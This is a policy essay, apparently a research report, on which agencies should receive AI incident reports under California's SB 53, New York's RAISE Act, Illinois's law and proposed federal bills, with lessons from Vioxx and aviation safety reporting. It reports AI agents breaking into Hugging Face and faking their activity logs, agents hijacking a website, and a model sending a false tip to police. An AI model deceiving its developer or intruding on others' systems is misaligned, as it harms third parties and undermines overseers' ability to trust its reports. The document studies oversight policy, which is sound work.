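In 2000 a large trial found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA did not get information about the risk onto the label until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a second trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo.

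In November 2004 David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, told the Senat​e that Vioxx might have caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He said his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions, which they denied. Graham's office could only advise the Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx and also decided what to do about dangers that emerged later.

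The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, to review the system. *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006) proposed that the two offices share authority over safety decisions after approval, and that someone from the safety office join each team reviewing a new drug. It also recommended a fixed six-year term for the FDA's commissioner, more money, and stronger powers over companies. It did not call for an independent drug-safety agency. The institute reasoned that risks and benefits need to be weighed together throughout a drug's life, which is hard if one agency knows the benefits and another knows the risks.

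Self-review explains only part of the delay over Vioxx. The FDA could not order a new label, so it had to negotiate one with Merck. In 2007, Congress gave the agency the power to order label changes and further studies.

No US office licenses frontier models, so the offices that receive AI incident reports have few approvals of their own to defend. That would change if an office that receives reports also tested models before release and had told the public that one was safe.

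### What nine industries suggest about who should receive reports

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven design choices. The table applies these to ASRS and California's AI law.

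| Design choice | ASRS | California's AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning and accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Anyone in aviation, to NASA | Frontier developers and the public, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Mainly safety | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has gone | Hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
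| Who knows the reporter's identity | NASA, briefly | The state |
| What happens next | Alerts, research and a public database | Annual summaries, sharing with other agencies, possible penalties |

Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems for companies, while agencies without enforcement powers usually run voluntary ones aimed at learning. People may trust those agencies more with their reports. A regulator may also avoid asking for reports that would make it look bad. Wei and Heim conclude that a government pursuing both goals might need more than one system.

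Companies would then have to work out where each report belongs. A single intake office could do this for them. The longer version of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* points to the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of pollution, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passes each to the right agency.

A neutral recipient does not guarantee that companies will report. NASA also runs a confidential system for railroads, modeled on ASRS, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. And the threat of enforcement can make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%.

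### How far aviation's experience applies to AI

ASRS receives so many reports that each reporter is hard to single out. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots. There are too few frontier developers to provide the same anonymity. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) therefore suggests hiding names mainly from other developers and outside experts. Government offices that can keep the information secure would see who had reported.

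Developers also have secrets to protect. A pilot who describes a missed instruction reveals nothing useful to a competitor, but a full account of an AI failure might reveal how the company trained the model. Kolt and colleagues propose sending training details only to the government and sharing safety information only with other developers that also report. Access to that information would make joining worthwhile, which the railroads' system apparently failed to do.

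The largest difference is probably in who faces liability. The FAA could remove the penalty that pilots feared because it was the agency that imposed it. A company also fears private lawsuits, and only a legislature could protect it from those. If the company in the earlier example would face a $50 million lawsuit once the incident became known, hiding it would cost $10.4 million on average, while reporting it would cost at least $50 million even if the regulator forgave the whole fine.

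Pilots' violations are mostly unintentional, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) doesn't waive penalties for deliberate ones. A company's lawyers and executives, by contrast, can discuss for days whether to disclose something. Washington Mutual's managers kept evidence of fraud from their regulator, and Cruise's staff didn't mention in their reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. A voluntary system would reveal little about companies that behave this way, so it can't replace a legal duty to report and a penalty for concealment.

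The closest equivalent to a pilot may be an engineer at an AI company rather than the company. At Cruise, a confidential message from any one of the employees who knew about the dragging would have been enough to alert regulators. Far more employees than companies could report, but only a few employees may know about a given incident, which makes them easier to identify. AI companies also have almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programs.

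Aviation gets both accountability and learning by handling reports differently according to severity. Investigators receive accident reports with names attached, while the Aviation Safety Reporting System protects people who report less serious events. California's law mostly covers the AI equivalent of accidents. A protected channel for near misses could therefore operate alongside it without weakening the duty to report deaths and injuries.

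### Safe harbors and the objections to them

A safe harbor is a rule that protects people or companies from a specific legal consequence if they meet certain conditions. The ASRS waiver is a safe harbor for individuals. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbors for AI developers, modeled on those in environmental and financial regulation, combined with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. In one survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court, though their actual behavior may differ.

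People harmed by an AI system have good reason to object to protecting a developer's report from use in lawsuits, because it might be the best proof of what went wrong. A legislature could answer much of this objection by protecting only the report, so that a victim's lawyers could still demand underlying evidence such as the model's logs and the engineers' emails. But the lawyers might not know which logs to ask for, and Wei and Heim warn that companies may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear lawsuits.

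Companies could also abuse a safe harbor, as the airline with the blank forms did, by reporting everything to escape punishment for it. The FAA's conditions on timing and intent would work fairly well for AI, but its five-year condition would not. A developer with thousands of employees might use up its one waiver almost immediately and then have no reason to report again.

The deterrence objection is that companies will take less care if they can escape punishment by confessing. Full forgiveness has this problem, but partial forgiveness mostly avoids it. In the first example, forgiving slightly more than 60% of the fine leaves the company paying just under $400,000, about what it would have paid on average had it hidden the incident. The company therefore has about as much reason as before to prevent incidents, and the office gets the report.

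## State homes: emergency offices in California and Illinois, a financial regulator in New York

California, Illinois and New York define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words, so differences in how they handle reports should come mostly from the host agencies and their powers. Only California's law is in force, so there is little experience to compare yet. The best evidence so far is California's response to the Hugging Face break-in, which the state's emergency office said no one had to report.

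The table compares SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the version of Illinois's bill that the state Senate passed.

| | California | Illinois | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's main work | Wildfires, floods and earthquakes | Disasters, homeland security and nuclear safety | Banks and insurers |
| Unit that handles reports | Cybersecurity center | None named | New AI and technology office |
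| Who pays | The state | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Power to write rules | Only to accept federal standards as equivalent | No general power | General power, including extra reporting |
| Power in the AI law to demand a developer's records | None | Audit reports, with redactions | None |
| Who can sue for failure to report | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
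| First annual summary due | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2028 |

### California's cybersecurity center

SB 53 names only the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), but the agency runs its reporting portal through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* shows. Developers use the portal to file incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, and the public can also report incidents there. According to the California State Assembly paper, the center mainly shares intelligence about cyber threats and coordinates the response to attacks.

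That makes Cal OES a more suitable host than its name suggests, because a report like the Hugging Face one would be close to the center's everyday work. The center can already reach California's public bodies through a national network that shares cyber threat information, in which it sponsors free membership for them. It would have to warn private companies through other channels.

Funding is less secure because SB 53 charges developers no fee, so the AI work competes with Cal OES's other duties for state funds. After a bad fire season, the AI work could lose out, as FEMA's smaller duties did.

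### The August 2026 hearing

On August 10, 2026, two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, the deputy director in charge of Cal OES's homeland security division, told them that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

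Incident reports alone can't settle her doubt. If Cal OES has received none, nothing reportable may have happened, or companies may have failed to report. The risk summaries are a better test. Large developers must send one every three months by default, so two rounds should have arrived by the hearing. Cal OES could disclose the number of companies that had filed while keeping the summaries confidential. A missing summary would not prove a violation, though, because a company can set another reasonable schedule and has to summarize only the assessments it has made.

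### Was it the wording or the host?

Only the fourth of California's categories, deception of the developer, could plausibly have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood's investigation found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exclusion for evaluations meant to elicit deception does not obviously apply. But lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

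Snow's conclusion may have been right, but he gave it 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand a developer's records, so his staff could not have checked the logs unless OpenAI had volunteered them.

Cal OES did not change its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". A cybersecurity center would naturally see the event as a break-in, but the legal question was whether the models had deceived OpenAI. One sentence from a press office is weak evidence of how the staff reasoned, though, and they were not alone in overlooking deception. The Assembly's background paper for the hearing described SB 53 as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omitted the fourth category, deception.

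A specialist office under the same law would probably not have received a report either, because the developer decides whether to file one. It might have asked OpenAI for the logs and challenged its reading of the fourth category, but OpenAI could have refused. The statute's wording and the lack of investigative power therefore explain most of California's failure. The host agency's background can at most explain why it reached a conclusion so quickly.

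Even without a report, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the break-in, using general powers that do not depend on SB 53.

### Proposals to amend SB 53

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend its AI law to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise that organization's confidential information. The legislative session was in its final days, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time.

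OpenAI's wording would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, since the agents obtained private data. But under the 15-day deadline, the report could still have arrived as late as August 4, two weeks after the company told the public. The change might have been more useful in May, when OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, according to a Reuters report cited by Mission Local. An incident report could have alerted the state weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, if OpenAI knew about the hijacking at the time and it put confidential information at risk. The proposed wording would still not cover a model that escaped onto the internet without affecting anyone else's systems.

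State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, argues that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and incident reports to the Attorney General within 72 hours. A model acting on its own in ways no user had requested would have counted as an incident only if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so someone would still have had to judge how dangerous the agents' behavior was. Newsom's office replied to Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

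### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and the House passed it unanimously (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The act requires developers to send each incident report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security as well as to the Attorney General.

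Illinois's emergency agency has one technical specialty that California's lacks, which is nuclear safety. Illinois has 11 operating power reactors, more than any other state, and it created its own nuclear safety department after Three Mile Island. In 2003 it merged that department into the emergency agency. The agency's nuclear staff monitor radiation around the plants, follow data from the reactors, and license people who use radioactive materials. FEMA depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to tell it what is happening inside a reactor, but the Illinois agency's own specialists can interpret much of what a plant operator reports.

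Very little of their knowledge applies to AI. A radiation specialist has no special ability to tell whether a model deceived its developer. The agency's managers may have more relevant experience, because they have had to recruit technical staff, pay them partly from fees on plant owners, and act on their advice in an emergency. They could build a small AI team in the same way. But the bill does not specify which part of the agency should handle AI reports, so the reports might just as easily go to disaster planners.

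Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, each large developer pays a share of the estimated yearly cost, plus any shortfall from earlier years. These fees should protect the work's funding from the agency's other needs. Responding to a flood would not directly use that money, although it could still take up the director's time.

Sending reports to the Attorney General gives Illinois a second office with its own legal right to the evidence, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation lacked when it tried to check on Washington Mutual. But a developer's lawyers will write every report knowing that the office that can sue the company will read it. This would worry them somewhat less in New York, where the AI office is only required to consider passing reports to the Attorney General.

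From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that no other state requires this. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. This gives the emergency agency access to skills it would struggle to hire, although the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

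The audit may do little to reveal unreported incidents. The Senate's text limits it to the section on safety frameworks and transparency reports, and incident reporting is in a different section, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the act's obligations generally. An auditor would at least check whether the company followed its own plan for identifying and responding to incidents. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its own framework and still release a dangerous model.

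### How New York came to choose its financial regulator

New York first chose the same kind of agency as California and Illinois, an emergency office. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to report incidents to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services within 72 hours (Willkie, 2025; DLA Piper, 2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a rewrite. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". AI companies had been urging her to follow California's law more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State New York (2025) reported that her proposal replaced the whole bill and that legislative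 leaders strengthened the proposal before she signed. Under the final text, which she signed in March 2026, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

Her objection doesn't explain the choice of host agency, and neither does the wish to match California, which would have meant keeping an emergency agency. The department may have appealed to Hochul because it already collects fees and incident reports from the companies it supervises, but that is a guess.

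Under Terry Moe's theory, opponents of the law may have wanted a host agency that would neglect it. The final act doesn't fit this explanation well. The rewrite cut the maximum fines, but it also gave the new office funding from developers and the power to write rules.

### DIGIT, the new office

The office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, and it reports to the head of the financial department. On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). He joined little more than three months before the law takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who used to head compliance at an AI security company. He is well prepared to run a registration system and draft rules, but DIGIT will need other people to read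 a model's logs.

DIGIT's registration portal opened on November 10. Large frontier developers have until January 1 to file a statement of who owns them and whom the state can contact. New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires them to split all direct and indirect costs of administering the law. Fees from the companies it oversaw also funded the Office of Thrift Supervision, but a bank could switch to another regulator, which would then collect its fees. An AI developer can avoid DIGIT only by keeping its models out of New York.

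DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register or leaves false information uncorrected. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company the rule covers. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties for failing to report an incident, and only from large frontier developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

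DIGIT's most unusual power is that it can consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. The act gives information after an incident as an example, so DIGIT could ask for a full technical account after a company's first short report. It might also be able to require reports of near misses, which, without a new statute, would fix much of what went wrong in California. Developers could argue in court that the legislature deliberately defined incidents more narrowly, and it isn't clear that the Attorney General could seek penalties for breaking such a rule.

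On November 17, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Like DIGIT, the unit was still hiring weeks before the law took effect.

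### What a financial regulator knows

The Department of Financial Services has more experience than either emergency agency in checking what companies tell it. Since 2017, its Cybersecurity Regulation, which Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* discusses alongside the new office, has required financial companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Staff therefore already receive hurried first reports and decide which ones need follow-up.

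They also catch companies that don't report incidents. In 2020 the department examined a lender called Residential Mortgage Services and found evidence of a 2019 break-in that the company had never reported. The lender paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2021. The department found the evidence because it can examine the lenders it licenses, but the RAISE Act gives DIGIT no similar power over AI developers. DIGIT can draw on colleagues who know how to inspect a company, but it has to wait for developers to report their failures.

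The department has taken on an unfamiliar technology before. It began licensing cryptocurrency companies in 2015 and later built a specialist unit to supervise them. That suggests it can hire people from outside banking, although cryptocurrency companies handle customers' money, which makes them much closer to its earlier work than AI models are.

The New York Department of Financial Services' mission could still work against DIGIT. In a statement to legislators, the department described that mission as building an "equitable, transparent, and resilient financial system". It also said it had begun setting numerical performance indicators. As Biber's theory predicts, managers might then prioritize registrations and on-time reports, which they can count, over noticing that two companies' models had failed in the same way.

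AI incident reports may also have to compete with DIGIT's other work. Hochul originally planned for DIGIT to oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws generally, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). If it takes on many complaints about more familiar technology, it could easily give low priority to a few highly technical reports from AI developers.

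The state may be able to get the missing technical skill from elsewhere. On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched a center at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). The center will bring together more than 80 researchers to test advanced AI systems independently, with help from a state-backed computing program, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). They could help DIGIT interpret a report, but the act authorizes DIGIT to send reports only to other "governmental entities". The center's interim directors come from Cornell Tech and Columbia, which are private, so DIGIT would probably need to hire such researchers as contractors before showing them a confidential report.

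Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the act is also too narrow. It covers developers according to how much computing power they use, but the risk from an AI agent depends more on its independence, its tools and where people use it. A developer may never learn what people do with a model they can download and run themselves. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang also point out that no standards exist for reporting or analyzing AI incidents. DIGIT could write a standard form under its current powers, but it probably could not extend the law to every company that uses an AI agent.

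A proposal to expand the law was already circulating in November. It would require audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, and possibly limit the computing power companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). More authority to examine development would fill DIGIT's largest gap. A power to limit computing would change the office's character, because developers would be reporting their failures to an agency that could restrict their next model.

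### Sharing reports between the states

The largest developers will usually have to report the same incident to all three states, but sharing reports could still help, partly because the deadlines differ. New York and Illinois could receive a report up to 12 days before California does, and either could tell Cal OES to start asking questions.

The laws also differ in reach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, while California's has no such limit. An incident involving an unreleased model, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, could therefore be reportable in California but not in New York if the company kept the model entirely outside New York. The other 47 states receive no reports.

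Narayan proposes that New York share reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, and argues that this needs no new legislation. New York's act supports the idea, because its phrase "other governmental entities" could include agencies in other states. Access to the platform is also an advantage of choosing a financial regulator as host. But its users elsewhere are presumably other financial regulators, so Cal OES and the Illinois emergency agency might need to be given access.

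Getting reports back from those states could be harder. Illinois's bill allows its agency and Attorney General to send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate State agencies", which most naturally means Illinois agencies. California's list is similar. Both states might have to pass reports through a federal agency or amend their laws.

Reports that New York shares with another state might also become public. New York exempts them from its own public records law, but it can't control what the other state must release. California's exemption, in the text published by Counsel Stack, covers reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services pursuant to this section". It is unclear whether that would protect a report that a developer filed in New York and DIGIT then forwarded to California. The states could agree in writing on how to handle each other's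 reports, but an agreement could not override a public records law, so DIGIT might have to remove sensitive details from the warnings it sends.

New York has planned better than Illinois for the possibility that federal reporting rules replace the states' own. Both measures let a developer meet the state's reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. New York requires the developer to send DIGIT a copy of each federal report at the same time. The Illinois bill has no such requirement, so its emergency agency could be responsible for analyzing incidents without receiving reports of them.

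## US federal homes: the Commerce Department and the security agencies

If federal rules replace state rules, developers will probably report incidents to the Commerce Department, because both of the main House bills on incident reporting would send reports there. The White House is working on a separate process, under an official at the Department of War, that so far depends on the companies' cooperation.

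### The Commerce Department's other work

The Commerce Department's main job is to help American businesses grow. One of its agencies helps companies sell abroad, and since 2025 the department has run a program to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to models. A warning that an American model had escaped its developer's control could drive away that developer's foreign customers. Promoting AI exports and publicizing AI failures would sometimes conflict, as leasing and safety did at the Minerals Management Service.

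The department also restricts some of the companies it promotes, because its Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of advanced chips. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licenses. President Trump negotiated the deal himself, so although it appears to put revenue ahead of security, it would probably have happened even if the bureau had belonged to another department.

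The National Weather Service is a closer precedent, because it belongs to Commerce and issues public warnings. On September 1, 2019, Trump wrote that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama. Within about 20 minutes, the service's Birmingham office told the public that the hurricane did not threaten the state. Five days later, after the White House had complained to the Commerce secretary, the service's parent agency issued an unsigned statement criticizing the Birmingham office. The department's inspector general concluded in 2020 that the department had rebuked forecasters for doing their jobs. The correction still reached the public in time because local forecasters did not need the secretary's permission to send it, and an AI office in Commerce would need the same freedom.

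The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also part of Commerce but has a different mission. Since 1901 it has worked on measurement and helped write technical standards, which are voluntary unless another body makes them law. It does not regulate companies. Its main campus is in Gaithersburg, Maryland, far from the department's trade officials. The revenue and offshore staff at the Minerals Management Service were similarly separated, and Carrigan found little sign that one job had harmed the other.

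NIST also has some experience investigating disasters. In 2002 Congress gave it the power to investigate building collapses and demand evidence. Its investigators can't make findings of fault, and nobody can use their reports in a lawsuit for damages. They took three years to explain the collapse of the World Trade Center towers and another three to finish their work on a third building at the site. That pace is acceptable for revising a building code, but an AI warning would have to go out within days.

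### NIST's AI center

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute at NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models and write guidance on their risks. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal 2024. At $300,000 a person, the figure used earlier for a small state team, that would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it industry's main government contact for testing and also told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after a September 2026 executive order directed agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial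 intelligence".

The center's access to models has grown despite the change in tone. It has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let it examine unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 assessments. The agreements are voluntary, and NIST hoped they would encourage "voluntary product improvements", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

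These tests make the center better qualified to read incident reports than any other civilian office in the US government. Few people outside a company see an unreleased model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Engineers who have tested similar models would know which behavior is normal. Such knowledge is scarce in government. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI "remains concentrated in a handful of companies".

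The same arrangement could make the center reluctant to embarrass a developer. A company that disliked a public warning could delay giving the center its next model, and nothing in a voluntary agreement would stop it. A model the center had already tested might also do something the tests had missed. The FDA faced a similar problem with Vioxx.

### Three designs in Congress

The House has produced three proposals for a federal AI safety office, all in the summer of 2026 and all built around the Commerce Department.

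| | Great American AI Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text dated | June 2 (discussion draft) | June 23 | July 22 |
| Main office | The AI center, set up by law | The secretary, with no separate office | A new Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Theft of model weights | Counts without an injury | Counts without an injury, as do credible attempts | Counts without an injury |
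| Model behavior | Loss of control, or failure of a safeguard | Attempts to evade oversight, deceive operators or resist shutdown | Loss of control, or deception that shows greater catastrophic risk |
| State AI safety laws | Includes a section on "federalization" | Leaves them in force | Overrides their reporting and audit rules |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Commerce secretary set up the center directly within 60 days. The draft lists NIST among the bodies the center must work with, which implies that the center would leave NIST. The first two of the center's five purposes are to keep the United States ahead in AI and to speed up AI adoption, and reducing national security risks is the fourth. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar mix of duties. Leaving NIST would also mean that the center no longer had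 a measurement agency between it and the secretary.

The draft's definition of an incident is so broad that it includes any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which could cover every time a user gets around a chatbot's safeguards. An office with a few dozen staff could not read all those reports. The FRONTIER Act, which has the same lead sponsor, dropped the phrase.

#### The AI Incident Reporting Act

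The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give Commerce 180 days to decide which models pose significant risks. Developers of those models would then have to report an event within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that it had occurred, and sooner if serious harm is imminent. Besides misbehavior and theft, they would have to report certain dangerous capabilities even if nothing had gone wrong. These include helping people make weapons or attack important computer systems, and speeding up AI research without being prompted to. Commerce could add categories by regulation.

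Near misses count under the bill if only luck prevented serious harm. The near-miss clause would not cover events that the developer's own safeguard stopped at the last moment, although many of these would still qualify as attempts to evade oversight. The bill's exclusion for tests is narrower than California's. It exempts behavior during a test only if the test was the sole cause, the model was not in regular use, and nothing suggests that the model would behave similarly outside the test.

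Much of the bill seems modeled on the aviation system. Courts could not admit a developer's report as evidence against that developer. Governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or punish it for the incident, though Commerce could still act on a report to prevent harm. A victim could still sue using evidence from other sources. The bill therefore provides use immunity without transactional immunity, a combination that Reynard thought might be enough for a reporting system to survive.

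The ban on regulation may go too far. If several reports revealed the same weakness at one company, Commerce could warn others about it but might not be able to use those reports to make the company fix it.

Under the bill, companies that hide incidents would risk far larger penalties than they do in California. The maximum penalty is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. In the earlier example, a company that reported an incident faced a $50 million lawsuit, and the regulator found only 20% of hidden incidents. If the company paid no fine for the incident itself, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $200 million to make reporting cheaper. The bill's maximum would exceed that after 100 days. Its confidentiality rules should also make the lawsuit less likely.

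The secretary could subpoena witnesses and records, but only those relevant to whether a company had obeyed the reporting rules. This would let Commerce check a report against a model's logs. It is less clear whether Commerce could investigate why the safeguards failed after confirming that the report was accurate. The bill also provides no money and does not designate who in the department should read the reports, so the secretary could give them to NIST or to the officials who promote AI exports.

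#### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives AI incident reporting to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Most under secretaries need the Senate's approval. The Commerce secretary would appoint this one without it, which would make it hard for the under secretary to issue a warning that the secretary opposed.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident copies California's four categories but drops the requirement that theft of model weights or loss of control cause death or injury. That change would bring in most of the publicly known breakouts if the under secretary reads "loss of control" broadly, a phrase the bill's definitions do not explain.

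The under secretary would receive incident reports, write the rules and license independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess the largest developers. According to the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model's development or use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days, renewable, on a full one. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, and failing to report an incident could cost $1 million a day. The summary gives no deadline for incident reports.

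The two bills give developers opposite incentives for candor. The first promises developers that the government will not use their reports to regulate them. Under the FRONTIER Act, reports go to an official who writes the developers' rules, in a department whose head can halt their work. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports and sue over violations, so a single report might reach dozens of enforcers. Developers may therefore leave information out, as Cruise did when it was worried about a single regulator.

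The FRONTIER Act is stronger on a different problem, which is how to stop a dangerous model when its developer won't. An office that can only collect reports and issue warnings has to rely on the developer to act. According to the bill's summary, the secretary could intervene within days, subject to review by a federal court. A cleaner design would keep both powers but bar the office that reads routine reports from passing them on for enforcement, unless the developer had hidden something or the danger was immediate.

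#### What happens to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new incident reporting, transparency and audit obligations for catastrophic AI risk. Its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still enforce general laws, such as those on consumer protection.

If those state duties ended, California's cybersecurity center and New York's DIGIT, which analyze the reports, would stop receiving them, while the states' attorneys general, who bring lawsuits, could opt in to the federal reports. That would be an odd result for New York in particular, because DIGIT is only now hiring staff for this work.

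Because the AI Incident Reporting Act leaves state laws in place, a large developer might have to report one incident to five offices: Commerce, Cal OES, DIGIT, the Illinois emergency agency and the Illinois Attorney General. This would be a nuisance for the company, but a mistake by one office would matter less because the other four would have the same facts.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, though sponsors often reintroduce such bills. Even if the AI Incident Reporting Act passed, reporting would have to wait for Commerce to write regulations defining which models the act covers. California avoided that delay by putting its definitions in the statute.

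### The White House task force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, as ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes him. The force has no budget and no authority from Congress, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, and it answers to the president and the White House chief of staff. Its four leaders all have other jobs:

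- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the chair.
- Emil Michael is the under secretary for research and engineering at the Department of War.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).
- Scott Kupor runs the federal personnel office.

The force grew out of a one-page accord that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk signed in September. The accord has no penalties or timeline. Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony but declined to sign. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

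The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day window to work out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The window closes on February 12, 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

Michael is to build the system through which developers will report. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the system is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The force does not appear to have published a form, a deadline or an address for reports by early December.

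Its leaders did warn companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They have several ways to pressure a company that delays, since between them they influence defense contracts and lead a consumer protection agency. But a company that stayed silent would break no reporting law. The force could also disappear when the president loses interest, and any archive of reports might have no permanent owner.

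Immediate reporting also does little about slow detection. Hoefer describes a case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. Police complained of a delay of about two months, but nearly all of it passed before Anthropic knew it had anything to report.

### The October 2026 practices

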